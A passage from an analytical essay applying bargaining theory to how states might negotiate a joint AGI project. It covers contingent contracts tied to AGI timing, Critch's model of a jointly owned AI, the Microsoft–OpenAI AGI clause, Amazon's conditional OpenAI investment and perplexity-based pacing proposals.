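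If three states each put their own chance of making the next offer at 70%, their estimates add up to 2.1, so their optimism is 2.1 − 1 = 1.1. Multiplying this by δ = 0.95 gives 1.045, just over the limit. Ali's results imply that, in a long negotiation between these states, rounds in which they can agree alternate with rounds in which they cannot. If a deal is possible next round, each state expects to make the offer and gain the advantage of doing so, so none will settle for less now. In the round before that, they can see that the next round will end without a deal, so they expect less from waiting and can agree.

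These three states wait at most one round and lose only 5% of the prize's value. The loss can be much larger when there are more parties or longer gaps between offers. In Ali's simulations, when seven parties are each 90% sure of making the next offer and the prize loses 20% of its value every round, they wait three rounds and lose 49%. If the parties can make offers very often, the loss disappears, because the prize loses almost no value during a round. States that meet once a year therefore stand to lose more from this kind of deadlock than states whose negotiators talk every week.

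Changing the voting rule can also prevent delay. If only m of n parties must agree, the limit on δ times optimism rises from 1 to (n − 1)/(m − 1). A party that demands too much then risks being left out of the deal, so it settles for less. For three states that decide by majority, the limit is 2, which δ times optimism can never reach. Ali concludes that majority rule is the least likely of these voting rules to cause delay. If nine members need the votes of six, as under the two-thirds rule in Forethought's proposal, the limit is 1.6. However, Ali's calculation does not account for the proposal's unequal votes.

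Voting rules bind only states that have already agreed to them. Two governments cannot outvote a third and make it join an AGI project, and the third can stay outside and race to build AGI itself. Voting rules may therefore speed up decisions inside a joint project more than they help to create one.

Confidence can shorten some negotiations. Yildiz's review describes an example by Alberto Galasso (2010), in which a company bargains with one of two neighbouring cities over where to put a factory. The city without the factory still benefits from having it nearby. If this benefit is large, a city may hold out, hoping its neighbour will pay for the factory. A city that is sure the company will come back to it has less hope of that, so it settles sooner. A small country that could use a joint project's technology without joining would have a similar reason to hold out.

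### A prize that may grow

In the models so far, the prize only loses value over time. Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, lets the size of the prize change at random. Waiting can then make sense because the prize may grow, but optimistic parties wait too long.

To put numbers on Ortner's simplest example, suppose a prize is worth 30 now and has a 10% chance each round of rising permanently to 100, with a discount factor δ of 0.8. A single owner would take the 30, because waiting is worth only about 28.6. If two parties are each certain of making the next offer, their expected payoffs from waiting add up to 31.7, so they delay agreement. The delay comes from their optimism about the moment when the prize is large, and optimism about their strength while it is still small has no effect on it.

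Ortner finds that this waste also disappears as offers become more frequent, unless the party that is stronger today is likely to stay stronger for a while. A lead in computing power probably lasts longer than a round of talks, so states might wait too long even if they negotiated constantly. But the result does not directly apply to States A and B, because Ortner assumes that the parties agree on how the prize is likely to grow, and these states disagree about that.

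### What AGI would do to the talks

None of these models deals with AGI, so applying them to it requires inference. Much depends on what would happen to the talks once one state had AGI.

If a decisive lead would end the bargaining, the arrival of AGI is a deadline with an unknown date. Simsek and Yildiz's reasoning implies that this uncertainty should make states less inclined to hold out until the last moment. But in their model both parties get nothing when time runs out, which would fit a race that ends in catastrophe or that a third country wins, but not one in which the winner keeps the gains.

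The difference can decide whether there is a deal. Suppose again that the talks have a 20% chance of ending each round, but now they end because one state has built AGI and taken the whole prize. A state that refuses every offer and waits for AGI can expect 79% of the prize's current value, multiplied by its chance of winning. That is about 55 for A and 48 for B. The total of 103 exceeds the prize's value of 100, so they never agree. The same two states settled immediately when nobody collected anything at the end. Uncertainty about the date does not help here, because neither state needs the other's consent to collect its winnings. The costs of racing could still make a deal possible if they were, in this example, 2 for each state.

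Yildiz's theorem about lasting optimism does not apply here for the same reason. It covers parties who are optimistic about their share of a future agreement, and Yildiz notes that parties who expect to take an outside option may never agree. If A and B each expected that they could walk away next round with 55 out of 100, together they would demand more than 104 today, however long the talks might last. Delay can be avoided when only one side's alternative is in dispute. In one of Yildiz's examples, one party is sure that it could walk away with something valuable, and the other thinks the first party would get nothing. If the negotiation could last long enough, it ends at once, either in a deal or with the first party leaving.

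A winner might also have reason to keep bargaining, for instance because its rival still had secure nuclear forces. The arrival of AGI would then be more like an election than a deadline, because it would determine which state was stronger for years to come. If both states expected to be the stronger one, they might put off any agreement until they knew. Ordinary elections could have the same effect on a smaller scale, if a foreign government thinks the next American president will offer better terms.

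New AI models could also encourage states to wait, since each release is public evidence about who is ahead. Yildiz's learning model gives a rough idea of how quickly that evidence would have to reduce optimism. With optimism of 0.3 and a discount rate of 5% a year, states wait if their optimism would halve in less than two years, and settle at once if halving would take six years or more. Disagreement about whose models are better might fade fast enough to make states wait. Disagreement about whether AGI will come from software or from robots would probably last much longer, because a test result that impresses one side may mean little to the other. This deeper disagreement would therefore be less of an obstacle to an early deal, provided that neither state meant to win the race alone.

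It is also hard to choose a value for δ. In the models, the parties can divide the prize on the day they sign, and every round of argument makes it smaller. A joint AGI project would not have much to divide until it succeeded. The states' losses from signing late are the money they spend on duplicate research in the meantime and the risks they run. If they think these losses are small, they will wait more readily. When they lose the equivalent of 2% of the prize with each year of delay instead of 5%, the optimism needed to make them wait for a deadline five years away falls from 0.29 to 0.11.

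The models fit worst when states disagree about the deadline. Simsek and Yildiz assume that the parties agree about when it will come. Yildiz lets the parties disagree about how likely the talks are to break down, and finds that this causes no delay because the more worried party accepts less. But in that model too, both parties get nothing after a breakdown, and they agree about who is likely to make each offer. State A and State B disagree about the date and the winner, and the winner would collect the prize.

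Suppose A expects AGI in five years and B expects it in twenty, with their usual odds, a prize that goes to the winner and δ at 0.95 a year. Waiting for AGI is worth 54 to A and 22 to B, so a deal is possible today. A expects the evidence to convince B that AGI is close, after which B would want 46. B expects A to learn that AGI is far away, after which A would settle for 25. A would therefore want to sign before B changes its mind, while B would be tempted to wait. In Yildiz's learning model, by contrast, both sides wait to persuade each other.

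## How contingent contracts can turn disagreement into agreement

A and B disagree about when AGI will arrive, and each expects the evidence to prove it right. They could wait for the evidence before making a deal, or they could sign a contingent contract now, which is an agreement whose payments or shares depend on a later event. Such a contract can contain a side bet, a transfer that depends on an event to which the parties give different probabilities.

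### Why earlier models predicted delay

*Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yildiz 2002) studies two parties who can write contingent contracts. Each owns an asset that will pay out on a fixed date. Public news about the payouts arrives before then, and the parties may disagree about what that news will be. At each date, one party proposes a contract and the other accepts or refuses. If they never agree, each keeps what its own asset pays.

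This model has no discounting, so the prize does not shrink while A and B argue. Waiting still hurts them because it destroys chances to trade. Once news is out, nobody will insure against it or bet on it. If A and B both learned that AGI was a month away, they would no longer disagree about the date, so they could not bet on it.

Yildiz proves that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium, on terms that no other contract could improve for both parties. In most cases it is the only equilibrium. The result has four main conditions:

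- Contracts can depend on every event that affects the payouts and every event about which the parties disagree.
- The parties make offers one at a time, and each offer lapses before more news arrives.
- Both dislike risk, and neither has private information.
- Both carry out whatever they sign.

Other models of optimistic bargaining predict delay because they let the parties divide a sum of money but not bet on the verdict or on who will be stronger next year. Yildiz concludes that the delays in this earlier work, including Yildiz's own, rest on an implicit assumption that side bets are impossible.

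One of the paper's examples shows how people can be worse off without a bet. Two owners are each practically certain that tomorrow's news will favour their own asset. The favoured asset will pay 16, and the other will pay either 9 or 0, with equal probability. Both owners are cautious, and their satisfaction from a sum is its square root. A sure 16 therefore gives a satisfaction of 4, while the risky asset gives 1.5 on average.

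Suppose the owners can trade only shares in the two assets and fixed sums of money. Owner 1 makes an offer today. Tomorrow, after the news, Owner 2 will offer Owner 1 just enough to match what Owner 1's own asset is then worth. That takes 64/81 of both assets if the news favours Owner 1, and one ninth if it favours Owner 2. In the second case, Owner 2 keeps the rest, with a satisfaction of about 4.24.

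Owner 2 is sure the news will favour it, so it expects 4.24 from waiting. No sale today can give Owner 2 that much without leaving Owner 1 below 4, because each owner would be giving up shares in an asset it thinks is good and getting shares in one it thinks is bad, so they wait. If they could bet on the news, they would sign a contract today that gives both assets to whichever owner the news favours.

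| | Owner 1 expects | Owner 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Never trading | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting for the news, then trading shares | 4 | 4.24 |
| Betting both assets on the news | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In another version of the example, the owners agree on every probability but can swap only shares, not cash, and they still wait. The restriction on what they can sign causes the delay in both versions, so different beliefs are not essential to it.

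The quick expiry of offers also matters. If Owner 1's offer stayed open until after the news, Owner 2 would wait and accept only if the news had made it a good deal. Owner 1 would foresee this and offer nothing. A state that proposes terms tied to AI progress should therefore let the proposal expire before the next important model release. The party that makes the last offer before important news can also demand more, because the other party loses the chance to trade on that news if it refuses.

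### A contract on the date of AGI

In the earlier example of a failed split, the prize was worth 100, A demanded at least 60 and B demanded at least 50. Suppose that they also disagree about the date. A thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and B thinks there is a 20% chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the prize is worth 100 in today's money whenever it comes. This contract, an illustration, gives each state most of the prize if its own forecast is right:

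| | AGI by 2030 | AGI later | What the state expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A receives | 80 | 20 | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 |
| State B receives | 20 | 80 | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68 |

Both states now expect more than they demanded, so both will sign.

The payments always add up to 100, but A and B expect to receive a combined 136 because they use different probabilities. An observer who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at q would expect A to receive 20 + 60q and B to receive 80 − 60q. If A's 80% is correct, A will receive 68 on average and B only 32. At most one state can be right about what the contract is worth, and both may be wrong. If the true chance is 50%, for example, each will receive 50 on average.

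The stake in this bet is 60, since that is how much moves from one state to the other depending on the date. The two states' expectations add up to

100 + stake × (A's probability − B's probability)

or 100 + 60 × 0.6 = 136. They need only 110, so a stake of about 17 would be enough. With a stake of 20, for example, A could take 65 if AGI comes by 2030 and 45 if it comes later, leaving B with 35 or 55. A then expects 61 and B expects 51. This smaller bet still satisfies both demands, and the loser has less reason to default.

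The formula also shows how much disagreement a contract needs. With a stake of 60, the two probabilities must differ by at least 17 percentage points. States that differ by less need a larger stake, and even if they bet the whole prize, they must differ by at least 10 points. Here a moderate disagreement would prevent a deal, because it would be too small to support a bet but the states would still be too optimistic about the race to accept a plain split.

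### How to set the shares

Karl Borch (1962) and Robert Wilson (1968) worked out how parties should share a risk, and Wilson allowed them to hold different beliefs. Their general rule is that each party should get more in the outcomes that it thinks likelier than the other party does. For every outcome, an efficient contract satisfies

λA × pA × u′A(xA) = λB × pB × u′B(xB)

Here p is the probability that a state gives to the outcome, x is the amount it receives, and u′(x) is the extra satisfaction it would get from one more unit. The weight λ reflects the state's bargaining strength. If A thinks an outcome is likelier than B does, the equation can balance only if A's u′ is relatively low, meaning A receives a lot in that outcome. *Bilateral Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Exposure Constraints* derives a similar rule for a contract between two institutions, in which the payments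 depend on the ratio of their probabilities.

The 80/20 contract follows from this rule if both states have logarithmic utility, so that an extra unit is worth half as much to a state that has twice as much. Then u′(x) is 1/x, and each state's share is proportional to its λ × p. With equal weights, the ratio of A's share to B's is 0.8 to 0.2 if AGI comes by 2030, and 0.2 to 0.8 if it comes later. If A had twice B's weight, A would take 89 in the early case and 33 in the late one.

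Risk aversion limits how large a stake the states will accept. If they cared only about their average payoff, they would keep raising the stake until the winner of the bet took everything. A state with logarithmic utility would value the 80/20 contract about as much as a guaranteed 61, which is well below the contract's average payoff of 68 but still above both demands.

### A contract on the size of the gains

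States can also bet on how much AGI earns. In the earlier example, A valued the prize at 200 and B valued it at 50. No proportional split worked because A expected 130 from racing and B expected 20.

Suppose B receives the first 25 of revenue and A receives everything above that. B expects to receive 25, which it sees as half the prize. A expects to receive 175 and thinks it is giving away only an eighth. Each expects to do better than it would by racing. Lenders and shareholders divide a company's income similarly.

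Like a cash buyout, this contract gives B, the sceptic, a fixed amount, but A does not have to raise the money in advance. In exchange, B bears the risk that the project will earn less than 25. B might also worry about selling a huge prize too cheaply, so A could add a tenth of anything above 25. B would expect this to add only 2.5 to its payment, but it would give B a share of the larger gains if A turns out to be right. A would still expect 157.5.

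Revenue is a poor measure of military gains. If A and B disagree mainly about those, they will have to bet on something else.

### An AI system with two owners

Contracts like these divide money, but the owners of a joint project must also decide what their AI system should do. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that might jointly own a powerful AI system. He proves that giving each owner's interests a fixed weight and having the system maximise the total can waste opportunities when the owners have different beliefs.

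In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split would give each only 20. If the robot instead puts fixed weights on the two owners' utilities, at least one owner expects less than 27, whatever the weights are.

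Critch's theorem covers longer sequences of observations and decisions. An efficient system must use each owner's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner, and it must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the system has since observed. If A and B start with equal weights and AGI arrives by 2030, their weights end up in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, the same as the shares in the 80/20 contract.

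Through ordinary learning, a system would rely more on the forecasts of whichever owner had predicted better. Critch's rule also gives that owner's interests more weight. Owners who refuse this rule forgo a bet that both would have wanted.

The effect compounds quickly. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and three unrelated events occur that A had each given an 80% chance and B had each given 20%. The ratio of their weights is then 64 to 1, so B has almost no influence. Few governments would risk losing control of a powerful AI system because of three bad forecasts. A treaty could guarantee each state a minimum weight, although this would rule out some of the bets that make the arrangement attractive.

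Critch does not present the theorem as a complete basis for a deal. A system that served one owner and ignored the other would also count as efficient, so the owners still have to agree on starting weights that leave each better off than it would be alone. An owner may exaggerate how well it could do alone, or lie about its beliefs. The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from those beliefs. Critch suggests that if Alice knows Bob has evidence she lacks, she might give him more control over the system in return for it. States could make the same trade by exchanging a laboratory's secret results for a larger say in the project.

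### The race that never happens

Yildiz's result requires contracts on every event about which the parties disagree, and A and B cannot meet that condition. They first lost their contract zone because they disagreed about who would win a race. If they develop AGI together, there is no race and nobody will know who would have won, so they cannot sign a contract that pays the winner. Litigants have the same problem, since a settlement ends the case before the verdict.

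Dates and revenues are different because, if the contract defines them well enough, everyone can observe them whether or not the states cooperate. But a bet on the date helps only if the states disagree about the date. Two governments might agree that AGI will arrive in 2029, agree on what it will be worth, and each expect to build it first. Since they assign the same probabilities to the date, the formula above implies that their expectations under any date contract add up to exactly 100, while their demands still total 110.

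Such states could look for an observable event to use as a proxy for the race. For example, they could compare their best models a year from now, just before merging their programmes. Suppose each state thinks it is as likely to lead in the comparison as it was to win the race, with A putting its chance at 0.7 and B putting its own at 0.6. If A gets 73 when it leads and 33 when it does not, and B gets the rest, then A expects 61 and B expects 51, so both would sign. However, the comparison would itself be a short race with 40 at stake, and each state would have a reason to cut corners until it was over.

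States could also bet on the reasons for their confidence. If one thinks AGI will come from software and the other thinks it will come from robots, a joint project could pursue both approaches and give a larger share to the state whose approach worked. This seems safer than comparing models, because neither state would have to race to win the bet. They would have to agree in advance on how much to spend on each approach, since the better-funded one would be more likely to succeed.

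### Racing with a limit on the loss

Litigants can bet on the verdict by going ahead with the trial. *Trial and Settlement* (Prescott, Spier and Yoon, 2014) studies high-low agreements, in which the two sides set a minimum and a maximum payment before a trial, and the court's award applies only within those limits. Each side expects to win and wants to bet on it, but fears an extreme result. This is why they reach an agreement and still pay for a trial, which seems odd, as Yildiz remarks in the review.

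The homeowner and the builder in the collapsed-roof case, who put their own chances of winning at 70% and 60%, might agree that the builder will pay $90,000 if the homeowner wins at trial and $10,000 if the builder wins. After trial fees of $10,000 each, the homeowner expects to end up with $56,000 instead of $60,000, and the builder expects to lose $52,000 instead of $50,000. By its own estimate, each side gives up a little on average, as people do when they buy insurance.

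Prescott and colleagues tested their model on claims data from a national insurance company and found patterns consistent with it. They also considered another use for these agreements, stopping the two sides from spending heavily on lawyers whose efforts cancel out.

Both uses could carry over to AGI. States that insisted on racing could agree that the winner would give the loser 20 out of the prize of 100. In the earlier model of two countries choosing a pace, this would cut the gain from accelerating alone from 20 to 12. A shared cost of 16 is too small to deter either state from accelerating in an all-or-nothing race, but under the agreement each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

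The limit on losses might also make a joint project possible. Like the consolation prize in the earlier example, it lowers both states' demands just enough for them to accept a plain split. But confident states might refuse the limit. Each would be giving up something it expects to win, so it would agree only if it worried enough about losing. The winner would also have to hand over the 20, and by then nobody might be able to force it to.

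### A carbon tax that follows the temperature

A contingent rule can work without payments between the two sides. In *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, McKitrick (2007) proposed setting a tax on carbon dioxide emissions according to how much the planet actually warms. People who expect little warming would expect the tax to stay low, while those who expect a lot would expect it to rise, so each camp could support the rule in the belief that it would get the policy it wanted.

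Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tax is $50 a tonne for each degree of further warming. A sceptic who expects a fifth of a degree would predict a tax of $10, and a believer who expects a full degree would predict $50. If they had to choose a fixed tax today, the sceptic might reject anything above $10 and the believer anything below $50.

McKitrick (2011) presents an academic version of the proposal in *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities*. Standard economic models can produce an ideal path for a carbon tax, but only by assuming away many of the uncertainties that people argue about. In *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*, McKitrick and Lee then compared a fixed tax with a contingent one in a model where people have different expectations. As beliefs about future warming diverged, support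 for the fixed tax weakened, but the contingent tax still attracted a majority.

The side whose forecast proves wrong has less to regret under this tax than under the 80/20 contract. If the planet warms quickly, the sceptic pays more tax than expected but also has more reason to want emissions cut, whereas if AGI comes early, B simply receives 20 instead of the 80 it expected.

A similar rule might suit states that disagree about how dangerous AGI is. They could agree to slow down if their systems began to fail specified safety tests. A state that considered the danger remote would expect never to have to slow down, and a worried state would expect protection when it was needed. The rule would work only if the systems failed the tests before they caused harm. The temperature-based tax has the same weakness, because emissions affect the climate after an uncertain delay and the tax may rise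 too late. The delay might be far shorter with AI, but states would also have much less time to react.

### Whether such an agreement is genuine

Economists usually approve of a deal that everyone involved prefers. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) argues that this is a mistake when people prefer the same thing for incompatible reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions is deciding whether to build a bridge to a fast-growing, Westernised neighbour. Some of its people dislike the traditions and expect the bridge to end them. Others love the traditions and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Both groups therefore want the bridge, but they cannot both be right about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and thinks it gives an outsider no reason to fund the bridge.

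The same objection applies to the 80/20 contract. A signs because it expects AGI by 2030 and B signs because it does not, so one of them will be disappointed.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a test that separates pure bets from more useful deals. They accept that two people gain by swapping fruit when one prefers apples and the other bananas, because tastes cannot be wrong. They are less convinced that two people gain by betting on the price of oil, because each expects to gain only because they think the other is wrong. A deal passes their test if everyone prefers it given their actual beliefs, and everyone would also prefer it under some single shared belief. A deal between an investor and an inventor who disagree about a new company's chances can pass, because there may be odds at which both would want the investment to go ahead.

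Whether A and B could both prefer their contract while sharing the same beliefs depends on the alternative. If the alternative is an equal split of 50 each, they could not, because A would prefer the contract only if the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 were above 50%, and B only if it were below 50%. If the alternative is a race, they could. Suppose both believed that the race was even and that AGI was equally likely to come before or after the end of 2030. Each would expect 40 from racing, after costs of 10, and 50 from the contract.

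*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts from a bet between two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and the same Robert Wilson who studied risk sharing. Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Wilson was 90% sure that it did not. They bet $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and they agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

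Brunnermeier and colleagues propose judging such arrangements by every belief that lies between those of the people involved. If an arrangement is wasteful by all of them, an outsider can call it wasteful without knowing who is right. By this standard, the AGI race is wasteful, like the pillow bet, because it leaves the two states with 80 between them whatever the true odds, while the contract leaves them with 100. The race also rests on incompatible beliefs, since A and B each choose it expecting to win. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

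The contract can therefore be worth signing even if it is partly a gamble, because it averts a wasteful race. This is true only if the states would otherwise have raced. If they could have agreed on an equal split after sharing their evidence, the bet adds risk without preventing a race. If both states have logarithmic utility and the odds on the date are even, the 80/20 contract is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 40, compared with 50 from the equal split. At the same odds, the smaller contract with a stake of 20 gives A 55 and B 45 on average, and the risk lowers the value of each share by only about 1, compared with 10 under the 80/20 contract.

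Gilboa and colleagues are particularly uneasy about bets by institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. Governments would be in a similar position, staking their citizens' share of the gains on officials' forecasts. They would have good reason to exchange evidence first, and then to bet only as much as they still need to reach agreement.

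## Defining and verifying the event that triggers payment

Under the 80/20 contract, A receives 80 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and 20 if it arrives later. If the best AI system in December 2030 does most office work better than people but cannot plan a laboratory experiment, A will argue that it is AGI and B will argue that it is not. The answer decides who receives 60 of the 100. The contract therefore needs a trigger, an event that decides which terms apply and that both states can recognise when it happens.

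A trigger should meet four requirements:

- The states read the definition in the same way when they sign.
- Each can check the evidence without relying on the other's word.
- An arbiter whom both accept decides doubtful cases.
- Neither state can easily bring the event forward, delay it or fake it.

The event that triggers payment should match what the states care about and be hard to dispute, but these requirements conflict. "AI that does most intellectual work" comes close to meeting the first, but people could argue for years over whether a system qualifies. A score of 90% on a named test leaves less to argue about, but developers can train their systems for the test.

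A trigger doesn't need to match AGI perfectly. In the earlier illustration, A and B would sign only if their expected shares added up to at least 110. Suppose the trigger is sometimes wrong, equally often in each direction, and both states know how often. The errors bring their forecasts of the trigger closer together, so they need a larger stake to reach 110.

| How often the trigger is right | A's estimate that it fires by 2030 | B's estimate | Smallest stake that works |
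|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 80% | 20% | 17 |
| 90% | 74% | 26% | 21 |
| 75% | 65% | 35% | 33 |
| 60% | 56% | 44% | 83 |

A trigger that is right 60% of the time would make the states gamble most of the prize, while one that is right 90% of the time would require a much smaller stake. A larger stake also makes cheating more rewarding. Raising the chance of a favourable ruling by 10 percentage points is worth about 2 to a state when the stake is 21, and about 8 when it is 83.

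The table assumes that the states agree about the trigger's errors. But B might expect AI systems to pass a certain test by 2030 while still being far from AGI. If A also expects them to pass, the two states have nothing to bet on.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known attempt to write AGI into a contract began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received a commercial licence covering only its pre-AGI technology. The contract, which became public during a 2026 trial, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's board would decide when a system met that definition, according to OpenAI statements that VentureBeat quoted.

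OpenAI's obligations would therefore end once its own board decided that AGI had arrived. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this, because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. According to court documents that GeekWire examined, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". The documents also show that Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing than from its capped return on the investment. The clause worked like a side bet between a believer and a sceptic, since OpenAI kept the rights to AGI and Microsoft thought it was giving up very little.

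The companies later made the definition more exact. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 news report on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this condition supplemented the test of outperforming people at most valuable work.

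The profit test protected Microsoft, since its licence could not lapse until OpenAI was able to pay its early investors in full. It also made the event more distant, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. But the test was less precise than it looks because it relied on a forecast. Accountants can check whether a company has earned $100 billion, but not whether its systems have "the ability" to earn that much, so the two companies could have disagreed about this as easily as about AGI.

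By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, and OpenAI (2025) published its main terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The agreement also tied some of Microsoft's rights to fixed dates instead of to AGI. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again and went much further.

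| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No change announced |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

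The panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration of AGI, but it offered no protection against a late one because it could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. That was reasonable for these two companies, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But the companies disclosed neither the panel's members nor its criteria, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. In a joint podcast, their chief executives had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier.

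On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

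The payments still depend on OpenAI's revenue, which is uncertain. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20% of revenue, and GeekWire cites a report that puts the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue. Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and the 2025 restructuring removed the limit on its returns. If AGI makes OpenAI very profitable, Microsoft will therefore benefit whether or not anyone calls the technology AGI. The companies have replaced most of their bet on the definition of AGI with something closer to the proportional split from the earlier examples.

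OpenAI appears never to have made a declaration, so the expert panel never had a case to decide, and the renegotiation does not show that such a panel cannot judge AGI. The companies also had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and analysts interviewed in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) thought that Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI and to reassure regulators. Both companies may also have come to expect AGI soon, which would have left less disagreement to bet on.

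The history is still discouraging for states. Microsoft and OpenAI had courts to enforce their contract and had worked together for years, but they preferred to rely on dates and revenue rather than a judgement about AGI. States often have no court to settle such a dispute. They also have fewer alternatives to a payment trigger, because a government cannot buy shares in a rival's national programme as Microsoft did in OpenAI.

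### Amazon's conditional investment

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and said $35 billion of it would follow "when certain conditions are met". The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* raised the possibility that AGI was one of them.

Amazon's disclosure, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), confirms the listing condition. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy them once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. GeekWire found that the public filing blacked out the milestone that would force a payment. Altman said at the time that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". This makes an AGI condition less likely but does not rule one out, because a deal can require a payment when AGI is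 reached without stopping at that point.

The agreement also released Amazon from its obligation to pay if, by 31 December 2028, neither event had happened and Amazon had not paid.

Amazon paid long before then. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, a filing of 31 July 2026 showed that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a share listing on 8 June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but it had not listed by the time Amazon finished paying. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon did not say which milestones released the money. Perhaps none did, since Amazon was free to pay early. The public record therefore shows a condition tied to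 a listing and to secret milestones, but no confirmed condition tied to AGI.

Secret milestones can work between two companies that both know the milestones and can go to court. They would be harder to use in a treaty, because legislatures and other members of a joint project would want to know what they were paying for.

### Test scores and perplexity

A benchmark, a standard test of what AI systems can do, seems to offer the objectivity that an expert panel lacks. States could use an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the one from the research group Epoch AI, so that a developer would gain less by training for any one of them. Small choices would still affect when payment is triggered. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year on its index, so setting the threshold 0.3 units too high would delay the trigger by about six months.

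A steady trend in the index creates a different difficulty. A and B can both extrapolate it, so they might forecast the same score for 2030 and disagree only about whether that score amounts to AGI. The contract could pay out on the score without any dispute, but A and B would have no disagreement about the score to bet on.

In late 2026 two leading AI companies argued over a simpler measure. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads N words and gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the words that actually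 come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. (In practice models predict fragments of words, so a contract would have to specify how to divide up the text.)

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. A model can become much better at writing software this way without becoming better at predicting text, so a laboratory could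 stay within a perplexity limit while its models grew more capable.

A state that gains from early AGI has a reason to exaggerate its models' abilities, unlike a laboratory facing a limit, which wants to look weak. Under the 80/20 contract, A could train a model on the text used in the test, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly. B could keep its best model out of the test. An arbiter could prevent memorisation by testing on newly written text, but would still need access to both states' best models. Even then, perplexity would be a poor measure of what the models had learned through reinforcement.

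Perplexity may still be useful for tracking progress. Laboratories could exchange figures every month, as long as no large payment depended on them.

### Argentina's payments for growth

Governments have already sold contracts tied to economic growth, and Argentina's led to a long lawsuit. When it restructured its debts in 2005, Argentina gave creditors securities that paid extra in years when the economy did well. A payment required national output to be above a set path and to have grown faster than a set rate that year. Creditors who expected a recovery could value these payments highly, while a government that doubted there would be one would expect to pay little.

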